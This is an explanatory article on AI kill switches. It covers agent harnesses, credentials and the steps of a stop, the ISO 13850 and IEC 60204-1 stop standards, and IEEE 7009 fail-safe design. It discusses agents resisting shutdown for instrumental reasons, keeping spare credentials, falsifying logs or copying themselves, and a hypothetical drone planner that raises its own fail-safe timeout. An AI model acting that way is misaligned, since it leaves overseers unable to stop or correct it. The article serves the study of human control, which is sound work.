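# Kill switches for AI systems: the IEEE and ISO standards and the difficulty of building a switch that works

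## What a kill switch for an AI system is and what it has to do

A kill switch for an AI system is any means by which people can halt the system quickly when it does harm. The term comes from machinery, where it refers to devices such as the red button at the foot of an escalator. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish standards for emergency stops on machines and, more recently, for intervention in autonomous and AI systems. Lawmakers in several countries have passed or proposed rules that require a stop. An AI system can be harder to stop than a lathe, where a button cuts the power to one machine in one room, because it may run on rented computers in another country, act through accounts at several companies and leave behind tasks that continue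 without it. *What even is an AI kill switch?* (Hall, 2026) quotes Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, as saying that a factory has one big switch for all its machines, while for AI such a switch is "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality".

### Kill switch, orderly shutdown and dead man's switch

Definitions differ on how fast a stop has to be. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes systems that let an organisation rapidly shut down processes it believes are contributing to an ongoing harm. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) is stricter and requires the switch to halt the task before any harmful action completes. Suppose a company uses an AI system to clear old log files off its servers, and the system gets a path wrong and starts deleting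 customer records. If an engineer stops it after five hundred records, the switch has worked by CSET's definition but failed by the stricter one. CSET's definition is closer to practice, since people usually notice a harm only once it has begun.

An orderly shutdown closes a system down in sequence and without damage. A kill switch skips the sequence to stop the system faster, even if that damages the equipment, and it has to be simple enough for a panicked operator or a bystander to use. Some systems cannot safely be stopped this way. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous activities, gives the example of a chemical plant. The running process keeps heat and pressure under control, and an abrupt halt can release them, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order. Machinery standards sort stops into categories partly on this basis. The file-deleting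 system falls somewhere in between. An immediate halt is best for most files, but stopping halfway through a database change may leave the records in a worse state than either finishing the change or never starting it.

A dead man's switch stops a system when an expected signal fails to arrive, instead of waiting for a stop command. On a jet ski, for example, a cord connects the key to the rider's life jacket, so the engine stops if the rider falls off. Nitzberg suggested to Hall that data-centre chips could work this way, computing only if they receive a message from the authorities every minute. If the faulty deletions wipe out the program that carries stop commands, an ordinary kill switch no longer works, but a dead man's switch still halts the system because the signal has ceased. Engineers call such a design fail-safe because a failure leads to a safe state. The drawback is false alarms,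 since a network fault also halts the system.

### What there is to stop: model, harness and credentials

The system is built around a model. Training a model produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A language model takes in text and outputs text, so to delete a folder, it outputs a request that names a command and a path. A separate program, called the harness, reads the request, checks it against any permissions the company has set, runs the command if they allow it, and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next request. The harness also holds the credentials (passwords and digital keys) for the company's servers. An AI system that uses tools in this way to act with little supervision is called an agent.

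The model's output therefore does nothing until the harness carries it out. According to Perez, this applies even to a refusal to shut down or a command that would disable the off button. Because the harness is conventional software, an administrator can stop it by revoking a credential, closing an account or cutting a connection, whatever the model produces.

This is encouraging for kill switches, but it depends on how the company has set up the agent's permissions. An agent that needs to clear log files needs the right to delete in one folder. If the company gives it an administrator's credential instead, because that is quicker to arrange, the harness will also carry out its requests to create new accounts or change the harness itself. Perez concludes that a stop has to rest on controls the agent cannot alter, disable or circumvent. More than a hundred contributors reached much the same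 position in the companion report on agents to Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues' *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). They ask developers to build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, as privileges of the surrounding system.

Companies already sell stops of this kind. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product, Agent Kill Switch, that blocks the credentials an agent needs for its goals. The maker says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that can be true only of the credentials the product covers. An agent that has created a second account for itself, or found a password in one of the files it was clearing, could use that instead.

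### Five steps from harm to safe state

A kill switch works only if every step in stopping the system succeeds. Someone has to detect the harm, someone with authority has to decide to stop the system, the command has to reach the system, the system has to halt, and it has to reach a safe state, in which it no longer threatens harm.

Detection is hard in the file example because the harmful and proper requests are both delete commands from the same account on the same servers. Perez thinks that in realistic settings an agent usually fails by taking one sensible-looking step after another until it has crossed a line, with no single step that would have justified a halt. Still, in a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori that Perez cites, a simple monitor caught 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. That warning is useful when a person approves each step, but it is very short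 when an agent issues several commands a second.

The person who notices a problem may not have the authority to shut the system down. A night-shift technician may see the records vanishing while the head of infrastructure, the only person allowed to take the agent offline, is asleep. Even people who are clearly allowed to act may not do so. Perez recounts the death of a man whose clothing caught in a Boston-area escalator in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone was free to use. Trained pilots are required to abandon an unstable landing approach, but they do so about 3% of the time, according to a Flight Safety Foundation figure that Perez quotes. Companies also have a reason to hesitate, because a shutdown costs them money and may help a competitor. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute,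 told Hall that the incentives work against using a kill switch even where building one is trivial.

The system that receives a stop command also has to check that the sender is authorized to give it. Perez cites a case from *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges at the request of a stranger. The stranger had only changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop that anyone can trigger is useful on an escalator, but on a company's servers attackers can use it too.

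A kill switch also depends on the route the command takes. If the engineer types "stop" into the agent's chat window, the harness passes it to the model as more text, and the model may not act on it. A command to the harness to carry out no further requests does not depend on the model's response. It may still leave some of the work running, because agents can hand work to other agents. If the file-clearing agent has started four helpers, one per server, halting only the original agent leaves all four helpers running. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) therefore combines the ability to interrupt a single agent with reliable tracking of every sub-process it has started or delegated elsewhere.

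Halting the agents does not necessarily halt their effects. A deletion job that an agent scheduled for midnight will run even if the agent no longer exists. Perez compares this with shutting down a process plant, and says a clean stop has to close off, in turn, the tasks already scheduled and the instructions already sent.

Stopping the agent does not repair the servers. The customer records are still missing, and if a billing program keeps working from the half-empty database, the harm continues after the agent is switched off. Perez imagines a more serious case, in which an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water, and the plants stay down for days after the agent is stopped. For this reason, Casper and colleagues define interruptibility as the ability to pause, redirect, stop and also reverse an agent's actions. They report a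 proposal from Google Cloud for "agent undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions into chunks that people can reverse as a unit. An old and simple remedy for files is to have the harness move them to a holding area for a month instead of deleting them immediately, but this does not work for a payment that has been sent or a password that has been published.

Perez also looked at how often harmful AI gets stopped. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded some 1,400 reported cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases that Perez kept, no stop occurred. Where a stop had been possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional in informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical capacity in physical harms and cases involving agents. The 80% figure probably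 overstates how often stops fail in general, since a system halted before it does damage is unlikely to appear in a collection of harms. The split between kinds of harm is more informative, because a better switch would have done little in the cases where nobody had clear authority to use it.

### Why a system might work against its own shutdown

An AI agent, unlike a lathe, might interfere with its own stop button, even if it has no fear of death or wish to live. An agent whose goal is to free disk space cannot free any once it is off, and the same holds for nearly any other goal. Staying in operation is therefore useful as a means to the goal, and a sufficiently capable system that selects actions by their contribution to its goal may select actions that prevent a shutdown. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that whether continued operation acquires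 this value depends on the system and its constraints, and that not every capable AI must resist intervention. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown without working against them. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* traces the idea to a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues, and later authors have worked out formally when an agent would be corrigible.

Corrigibility and an external stop can partly substitute for each other. A weak switch may be enough for a corrigible agent, but when nobody can be sure the agent is corrigible, all five steps have to work even if it falsifies the logs, keeps a spare credential or starts a copy of itself somewhere else.

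### Where to apply the stop, and who can

Feldgoise and colleagues call the part of the technology where people apply a stop the intervention level. These levels run from the hardware and physical infrastructure that an AI system needs to the software and communications through which it acts. They mention measures such as disconnecting chips, filtering network addresses, restricting access to the model service and blocking harnesses. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", who have technical control of the switch and can carry out a shutdown order. An owner need not be the company that made the model or the one that uses it.

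*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, supplies many of the names. It lists the responses to an out-of-control system in the United States in order, starting with monitoring and followed by five kinds of stop, with the most costly and least precise last. The right-hand column of the table below applies each stop to the file-deleting agent.

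| Stop | Who controls it | Why it may fail | In the file example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary network disconnection, or revoking credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about | The cloud provider cancels the agent's key to the servers |
| Shutting down the model | Developer | Copies already run on infrastructure outside the developer's control | The developer stops serving the model to the company |
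| Shutting down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised | The operator turns off the building's machines, other customers' included |
| Compelled network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, firms that rent out server space | One missed network path leaves a way through, and the legal powers are untested or ill-suited | Carriers cut the data centre off from the internet |
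| Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad | The data centre loses its mains supply |

The ladder has no separate rung for the harness, which in the example is the company's own program and the easiest part to reach. An engineer who can suspend the harness needs no one else's help. On the higher rungs, the company depends on outsiders, who may not know that anything is wrong.

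A stop can be narrow or broad at every level. On the network, it may block a single address or sever the links between many; in a data centre, it may disconnect one chip or the entire building. Feldgoise and colleagues note that broader action risks more collateral damage. Shutting down the data centre would save the remaining customer records, but it might also shut down a hospital's appointment system on the same site. Operators can also use measures short of a full stop. Casper and colleagues describe an IBM scheme that first limits how often the agent may use its tools, then isolates sensitive resources from it, and reserves an irreversible switch for critical cases.

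How hard it is to shut down an AI system depends mostly on whether anyone knows where it is running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls a last-resort shutdown relatively straightforward if the system is confined to data centres. Vermeer likewise told Hall that a local cutoff is probably trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") and that a worldwide one would be almost impossible. Both judgements can be right, since the easy case assumes that no copy of the weights is running anywhere else. Colgan and colleagues similarly caution that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can re-establish itself on other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

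The choice of switch therefore has to depend on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues propose that whoever orders a stop should ask where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify the result. The company with the vanishing records can answer the first three questions in minutes, because the incident originates in its own harness, suspending a credential would halt it, and its own engineer can do that. Those answers are not available when an agent has left a test environment without its operator's knowledge, and stopping it may require several broad interventions at once, under several owners. Verification can be difficult even in the simple case, since a log with no new deletions is good evidence that the agent has stopped only if the agent could not write to the log.

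## The emergency stop on machines: ISO 13850 and its companions

ISO 13850 has been the international standard for emergency stops since 1996. Its current edition, *Safety of machinery* (2015), applies to every machine, whatever energy drives it, except hand-held or hand-operated machines and those on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Three companion standards cover the electrical side of stopping (IEC 60204-1), industrial robots (ISO 10218-1) and how far people have to stay from moving parts (ISO 13855).

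### What ISO 13850 requires

A single human action, such as pressing a button or pulling a rope, has to trigger the stop. The stop has to work at all times and override every other function in every operating mode, but it must not disable other protection, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. It stays active until a person resets it by hand, and until then no start command has any effect. The reset only makes a restart possible. If a worker stops a conveyor to free a colleague's sleeve, a supervisor who presses "start" at another panel gets no response. When the worker later releases the button, the belt stays still until someone starts it separately. The previous edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), introduced the requirements for a manual reset and a mechanically latching button.

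ISO also requires that people be able to press the button without first thinking through the consequences. The designer must do that in advance, so that the machine stops without creating new hazards or needing further help from anyone. For example, some machine tools hold the workpiece with a magnet, which may have to stay on during an emergency stop because the workpiece could fly off without it. The night-shift technician in the file-deleting example has no assurance that stopping is safe, and might well hesitate to interrupt a half-finished database change.

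Each button normally stops the whole machine. Designers may divide a production line into sections if stopping everything would create hazards or disrupt production needlessly, as long as anyone at a button can tell which section it controls. They must consider what a person at the button can see, hear or smell when they draw the sections. The emergency stop is only a backup. ISO forbids using it as a substitute for guards, so a press with an emergency stop still needs a cover over its moving parts.

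### Three stop categories

IEC 60204-1 sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. Equipment makers such as Schneider Electric reproduce these categories in their documentation, and the American standard NFPA 79 has the same three, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*.

| Category | What happens to the power | Example | Allowed as an emergency stop |
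|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | A saw blade loses its drive and coasts to a halt | Yes |
| 1 | Kept on to brake the machine, then cut | A robot arm brakes with its own motors, then loses power | Yes |
| 2 | Kept on during and after the stop | A robot arm holds its position while an operator changes the operating mode | No |

The designer chooses between categories 0 and 1 based on a risk assessment, according to *Emergency stop considerations*, part of a JVL motor manual. Category 0 relies least on the control system, but a heavy part may coast for some time once its motor can no longer brake it. Category 1 usually stops such a part sooner. In the IRC5, an industrial robot controller, the motors brake the arm and the controller removes the power after about one second, according to *Protective stop and emergency stop*. Category 2 leaves the motors live, so a control fault could set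 the machine moving while someone has a hand in it. This makes it unsuitable for emergency stops, and wenglor's *Stop Category* says its only proper use is for changing the operating mode.

Software has rough equivalents of these stop categories. Ending an agent's process immediately resembles category 0. Letting the harness finish the current database change and then revoking the credentials resembles category 1. Pausing the agent while its credentials remain valid resembles category 2. Under the machine standard, this pause would not count as an emergency stop, because anything that resumes the agent restores all its powers.

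### From industrial robots to AI applications

The third edition of ISO 10218-1, *Robotics*, came out in February 2025 and replaced the 2011 version. It provides for three kinds of stop on an industrial robot. A person commands an emergency stop, a safeguard such as a light curtain triggers a protective stop when it detects someone, and a normal stop ends ordinary work, for instance at the end of a shift. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by a member of ISO's robotics committee, explains that the normal stop should reduce misuse of the emergency stop. ISO 10218-2, the companion part for complete robot installations, requires an emergency stop that ends all hazardous machine functions. But the emergency stop's default reliability grade is one step below that of the protective stop (performance level c against d, on a scale from a to e), which fits its role as a backup.

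*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) applies the robot stop to AI. The guideline, which is the AI Assessment Catalog of the German research organisation Fraunhofer, explains to developers and auditors how to examine an AI application. If the application has a high need for protection, its developers must show that it has a stop function that takes priority over all other functions, shuts down every threat from the parts under its control, gives people a way to control the threats the application creates, stays active until reset, and resets only on explicit confirmation. The catalogue bases this requirement on clause 5.5 of ISO 10218-1. The German original dates from 2021, so the clause number refers to the 2011 edition; the current edition covers stopping functions in clause 5.4.

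In the file example, priority means that the harness handles a stop before any delete request already in its queue. If the stop remains active until reset, neither a server restart nor a scheduled job brings the agent back. Explicit confirmation means that a person lifts the stop, so it cannot lapse after a timeout. The list omits two of the rules for machines. It does not require anything equivalent to removing the power, which for an agent would mean withdrawing its credentials, and it does not forbid a reset that also restarts the application. A harness that resumed its old queue of deletions as soon as someone reset it would break the rule in ISO 13850, but could still satisfy all five points.

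The catalogue also differs from ISO 13850 on what users need to know. A machine operator should be able to press the button without considering the effects. Poretschkin and colleagues regard a sudden shutdown of an AI application as a possible risk in itself, so they want evidence that potential users have been taught how to intervene and what may follow. They do not limit the stop to experts, however, and developers who restrict it to certain people must justify this in detail in terms of the risks.

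Developers do much of the remaining work before deployment. They have to identify scenarios that would require a full or partial shutdown, including cases without physical danger, such as discrimination that nobody can correct immediately. For each scenario, they compare the damage from stopping with the damage from continuing, and record who shuts the system down and how the organisation will cover the outage. They also have to describe the safe state that each automatic fallback leads to. In one of the catalogue's examples, a self-driving car that can no longer locate an object reliably may continue briefly if the last known distance was large enough for its speed, and otherwise should brake. Developers have to test these fallbacks separately, but they only have to document the stop function until a final real-world trial of all the safety functions together. The catalogue predates the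 EU's "stop button" rule and the ISO/IEC standards on the controllability of AI systems.

### Stopping time, for a robot and for an agent

Even a perfect button leaves a gap between the command and the standstill, and designers who follow ISO 13855 convert this gap into a distance. A light curtain has to be far enough from a robot that someone who walks through it cannot reach the arm before the arm has stopped. Until the latest revision, the formula was

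S = K × T + C

where S is the smallest permissible distance between the curtain and the danger, K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the time from the sensor's response to the end of the hazardous movement, and C is the distance a hand or arm can reach past the curtain before the sensor responds. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), from the German accident insurers, uses a walking speed of 1600 millimetres per second, a T of 0.3 seconds and a reach of 850 millimetres for an outstretched arm. With these values

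S = 1600 × 0.3 + 850 = 480 + 850 = 1330 millimetres.

If worn brakes raise T to 0.6 seconds, S grows to 1810 millimetres and the curtain is too close. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), keeps the first term, replaces C with a "reaching distance" and adds a supplement for factors such as measurement error. In DGUV's example, the supplement is 120 millimetres, which brings the total to 1450 millimetres.

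Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* defines T as the sum of the response time of the safety controls, the time the machine takes to stop and a tolerance. Designers who measure T have to use the highest of ten readings. T includes no time for a human decision because the curtain triggers the stop by itself. ISO's calculation does not cover people who run, jump or fall towards the machine.

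The same reasoning works for software, with an amount of harm in place of a distance:

harm before the halt = rate of harm × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

Suppose the file-clearing agent deletes fifty customer records a second. The table compares four arrangements, with invented but plausible times.

| Arrangement | Records per second | Detect | Decide | Act | Records lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
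| A technician notices and has to reach a manager | 50 | 120 s | 180 s | 5 s | 15,250 |
| The technician may act alone | 50 | 120 s | 10 s | 5 s | 6,750 |
| A monitor suspends the harness automatically | 50 | 2 s | 0 s | 1 s | 150 |
| The technician has to reach a manager, but the harness limits the agent's speed | 1 | 120 s | 180 s | 5 s | 305 |

In the first row, stopping takes only five of the 305 seconds, so a faster switch would hardly help. Authority to act alone saves more than half the records, and an automatic monitor saves nearly all of them if it recognises the harm. The speed limit does almost as well without any monitor. Robot designers also limit speed. IBF Solutions lists a mandatory reduced-speed function that limits a robot to 250 millimetres per second.

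Two corrections make the software formula more realistic. Commands the agent has already sent add a fixed amount of harm, much as C adds a fixed distance. The rate of harm may also grow, whereas a walking person's speed stays roughly constant. If the agent starts helpers and the rate doubles at the end of each minute, the loss in the first row rises from 15,250 records to 101,000. Software can also have a safety distance. For example, if a system holds deleted files for a month before erasing them, no files are lost if the agent is halted within that month.

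### The escalator, the process plant and the railway

People can take far longer to decide to stop a machine than the machine takes to stop. Perez treats the escalator as the simplest case of stopping, because anyone can see the danger, anyone may press the button, and pressing it is usually safe. The button met the requirement of a single human action, but no rider pressed it in the Boston-area accident at Davis station, shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026. Two riders tugged at the trapped man for a moment before walking on. Nobody called for help for about twenty minutes, and a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. The man, who was 40 according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026), died ten days later.

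The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. In the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026), the neighbouring city's fire department advises people to note where the buttons are before stepping on. On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. Elevator World's *MBTA Escalators Incident Resulting in Man's Death Sees Second Mishap* (2026) reports that this time a fellow rider pressed the button, and she escaped with a hand injury. Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. One case doesn't show that the campaign worked, especially since WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the rider who pressed the button was directly ahead of her. Publicizing the buttons also carries a risk, because an abrupt stop can throw riders off their feet. Washington's transit authority once avoided drawing attention to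 its buttons for fear of pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

An abrupt stop can cause the release that a process plant's operators want to prevent, so engineers build an automatic system to carry out the shutdown sequence. When a sensor reading crosses a threshold, the system closes valves and brings the plant to a defined safe state. In a common configuration, it also does this when it loses power or signal. People still have to interpret the alarms that come before the automatic shutdown. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, control-room staff attributed a series of alarms to a familiar problem with condensate, but the cause was a chemical release that killed four workers. It also matters who has the authority to stop the plant. After a refinery fire in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee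 recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit order one.

A train that stops unexpectedly can be hit by the train behind it. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, the guard of a stalled train in London had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and fix small explosive charges to the rail. A driver who set one off had to stop, then proceed with caution, and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. As trains became faster and needed more room to brake, guards could no longer walk far enough in time, so railways turned to radio, lineside telephones and a wire clip that sets the signals behind the train to danger.

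On modern trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who may carry on to the next platform because people can leave the train safely there. This works only if passengers know that someone has received the alarm. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm, saw no response and climbed out onto the track. Stopping software can also cause problems elsewhere in a system. If the file-clearing agent stops, the disks may fill up, and every program that relied on it to make room may fail.

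### What holds for machines and may fail for AI

An emergency stop button controls a machine in a known place. Even a large railway has fixed tracks and a control room. An AI agent, however, is often spread across several companies. Perez points out that the developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator can each stop part of such a system, but none of them can stop all of it. If the agent can open new accounts or start helpers elsewhere, nobody can define in advance which part of the system a button controls.

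The machine standards also depend on the designer knowing which state is safe. This can go wrong even with machinery. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes set to hold it without the air brakes. When a fire broke out in the locomotive, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With no engine running to supply them, the air brakes lost pressure. The train rolled into the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people. Regulators then introduced new rules for securing stopped trains. An agent may have no single safe state, because what is safe depends on what it is doing. If it stops after taking money from one account and before paying it into another, someone has to complete or reverse the transfer.

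A lathe has no model of its own emergency stop, so its designers have to allow for worn brakes, broken wires and accidental presses, but not for a lathe that works around the button. Human attackers have already tried something similar. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. Perez warns that an agentic AI system may itself model the stop mechanism and act around it. An AI application that only inspects car bodies for defects doesn't raise this concern, and a conventional stop suits it well. ISO added cybersecurity requirements to the robot standard in 2025, but cybersecurity usually aims to keep intruders out, and an agent already has valid credentials.

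## IEEE 7009-2024: fail-safe design of autonomous systems

An emergency stop works only if someone is close enough to press it. A delivery drone or an inspection robot in a nuclear plant may have nobody nearby, and it can lose contact with its remote supervisor. The standard IEEE 7009-2024 covers fail-safe design, in which a failure puts such a system into a safe state even if nobody gives a command. According to IEEE (2024), it gives developers, users and regulators a technical baseline of methods and tools for fail-safe mechanisms in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems.

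### From an ethics initiative to a standard

In 2016 IEEE launched a Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, which led to a series of standards projects numbered from P7000 (the P marks an unfinished project). IEEE approved the P7009 project on 15 June 2017. According to its authorisation form, *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), autonomous systems that keep operating after a malfunction can harm users, society and the environment, so the people who build and run them need clear technical criteria for ending "unsuccessful or compromised operations" safely. IEEE knew of no other standard or project with a similar scope. In the announcement that IP-Watch (2017) carried that November, the president of IEEE's robotics society complained that "incorrect information from fiction and imagination" had entered the public debate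 about robots.

IEEE expected about thirty people to work on the standard and a draft to be ready for a vote in December 2018. The vote began almost five years late, in November 2023, and ended in March 2024. IEEE approved the standard that May and published it on 5 July. The voting dates come from the working group's chair, Ken Wallace, whose short introduction to the group's sources has the same title as the standard, *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*. IEEE offers the 45-page standard free through its GET Program.

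### The scale from weak to strong

In the 2017 scope, IEEE promised procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong, with instructions for improving systems that did badly. The 2024 scope omits that sentence but keeps the sentences around it word for word. StandICT.eu, a European catalogue of standards, lists the standard as published but still shows the old scope, so its readers may expect a grading scheme.

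The scope statement is only a summary, so the standard may contain a scale that the statement omits. Wallace calls the standard a "requirement-based framework", which sounds more like a list of conditions to meet than a graded score, although a standard could have both. A customer should not read "designed to IEEE 7009" as a rating of how safely a product fails unless the supplier can point to a grade and the test behind it.

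Such a scale would be hard to build because the safety of a response depends on where it happens. A drone that lands at once when something breaks would score well over an empty field and badly over a motorway. Test results also depend on where the test takes place. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report by Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), describes a project on a robotic arm for capturing space debris. The software monitors could detect the faults that engineers injected, but some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware. The report says that IEEE 7009 provided "initial guidance", but that existing standards in general are poorly suited to systems that learn, adapt and work in open environments.

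### How the working group approached failure

*Evolution of the IEEE P7009 Standard* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2022) was written while the standard was still a draft, by eight people involved in the work, including Wallace and the first chair, Danit Gal. It lists three causes of failure: the natural stresses of the operating environment, the system's inadequate models of that environment, and wear in its components. Designers of ordinary machines already deal with stress and wear. Inadequate models are a more typical problem for autonomous systems, which can fail even when every part works. For example, a drone may fly exactly as planned into a crane put up after the last map update. The paper considers two use cases, one from a heavily regulated sector and one from a lightly regulated one. A method that relies on an inspectorate to check every design would be of little use in the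 lightly regulated sector.

The group also published a list of the literature it compiled to inform its work. The last version before the vote, from June 2023, had 322 entries. The version Wallace describes has 505, some of which the group collected for a later extension of the standard. The 505 entries include 365 systematic reviews (which combine the results of many studies), 70 individual studies and 44 standards.

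Wallace prints the search terms that the group used to find candidates for the list. Many come from risk management, such as "tolerable", "unacceptable" and ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable", a common test of whether a remaining risk is acceptable). Others cover the stages of a failure, with stems that match words like "anomaly", "detect", "diagnose", "inhibit" and "recover". None of the search terms refers to a stop, a shutdown, an override, a human operator or an attack. This is weak evidence about the standard, because the group also read beyond these searches, and Wallace warns that a source on the list did not necessarily influence the text. Judging by the terms, though, the group seems to have treated its subject as a matter of failure and risk, and paid less attention to whether a system obeys commands.

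### A delivery drone that loses its link

A drone that loses its radio link in flight can still finish its delivery if it switches to a second radio. Engineers call this fault tolerance. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a study of safety at the Large Hadron Collider particle accelerator, distinguishes fault tolerance from fail-safe behaviour, which takes over when the system can no longer guarantee protection. A fail-safe system may then end the hazardous operation by withdrawing a permit that the operation needs to continue.

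Withdrawing a flying drone's permit to run its motors would make it fall. Farrell and colleagues, in their workshop report, use the term "passive safety" for systems that remain safe when they perform no actions. A delivery robot parked on a pavement usually has passive safety, but a drone in flight does not. Cutting the power is a sufficient kill switch only for systems with passive safety.

The drone therefore needs a fallback manoeuvre. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, describes fail-safe supervision as a set of such manoeuvres and the conditions that trigger them. Each manoeuvre should end in a "minimal risk condition", a safe state such as a car standing on the hard shoulder. For the drone, this might be on the ground at the depot or a reserve landing site, with the motors off. The supervisor has to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition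 within a finite time and keep it in safe states on the way, which rules out a direct route home through a power line. Which states are safe, and which of them are minimal risk conditions, depends on what has failed. A drone with a damaged motor, for example, has fewer safe routes than one that has lost only its radio.

The designer must also decide how long the drone should wait for the link to come back. Suppose it flies at 15 metres per second, uses one per cent of its battery every thirty seconds whether flying or hovering, and has 16 per cent left.

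| Wind | Charge needed to fly home at once | Charge needed to wait two minutes, then fly home |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9% | 12.9% |
| Headwind of 5 metres per second | 13.3% | 17.3% |

In still air, the drone has enough power to wait and then reach the depot, but in the headwind it runs out about 400 metres short, even though the fallback works as designed. If the designer assumed still air, the drone has an inadequate model of its environment, which is the second cause that Farrell and colleagues list. A worn battery that holds less charge than its gauge shows would have the same effect. A better fallback would measure the wind while the drone waits and choose the reserve site once the depot is out of reach.

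Engineers have built similar fallbacks for underground mines, where satellite navigation does not work and a drone can easily lose its signal. In one project described in the workshop report, the drone retraces its path and lands. On the way back it may hit the mine's walls or equipment and, in the worst case, cause a fire or an explosion. The engineers tested the fallback in a laboratory and in simulation, but the report calls for stronger evidence for harsh conditions underground. It also lists guarantees for backing out after a loss of communication as an open question in a French army challenge for teams of people and robots. For road vehicles, the review of contingency planning warns that the fallback manoeuvre itself might cause a collision.

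A lost link is easy to detect because the signal stops, but if the drone misidentifies a pond as a lawn, no part of the system reports an error. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes an independent monitor that checks the AI component's output against explicit limits and triggers the safe state when the output violates them. The proposal draws on ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, which grades safety requirements from A to D, the strictest. An AI component with a grade D function is too complex to verify fully, so engineers pair it with a simpler monitor that they can verify, for example, to grade B. On the drone, the monitor could block any landing where the stored map shows water, but it would miss a pond formed by recent rain.

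### Human stops and systems that act against their fail-safe

IEEE's published abstract and scope mention neither a human-operated stop nor a system that works against its own fail-safe. The 2017 form comes closest to both. It says that operators, as well as developers and installers, need criteria for terminating operations, and it covers an "intended or unintended malfunction", which would include sabotage. Neither phrase requires the kind of stop button that ISO 13850 specifies in detail.

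A human-operated stop and a fail-safe have to work together. While the link works, the operator's stop command should start the landing manoeuvre and leave the motors running until the drone is down, much like a category 1 stop on a machine. Once the link is lost, the fail-safe is the only stop left. The two can also conflict. An operator who sees that the reserve landing site is full of people needs a way to redirect a landing that the drone has already begun.

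A system can defeat its fail-safe without any part breaking. Suppose the drone's planning software has learned to complete as many deliveries as possible and can change its own settings. Each unnecessary return to the depot means one fewer delivery, so the software can complete more by raising the waiting time for a lost link from ten seconds to an hour. The fail-safe then almost never triggers. This involves no stress or wear, and the planner's model of its surroundings may be accurate, so the case falls outside the three causes listed in the working group's paper.

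A separate controller would prevent this if it held the waiting time and the planner could not change that time. In the workshop report's nuclear inspection project, the robot's safety system runs in parallel with the control system, and the two must be physically separate and independent. Nuclear engineers separate such systems so that one fault cannot disable both. This separation also makes it harder for the control software to interfere with its own supervision, provided the software has no other route to the safety system, such as a shared password.

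*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies safety engineering to AI systems that may escape control, and states the requirement more directly. Nobody should deploy an AI system in a way that creates dependencies preventing a safe rollback or emergency shutdown at any point. If such a dependency arises anyway, the shutdown capability must be restored before the AI takes further actions that affect safety. When the AI acts faster than its overseers can detect and intervene, the system must slow it down or hold back its output, as the speed limit did for the file-clearing agent. When the AI has influenced the tools that monitor it, those tools must be quarantined until people can re-establish them from independent sources.

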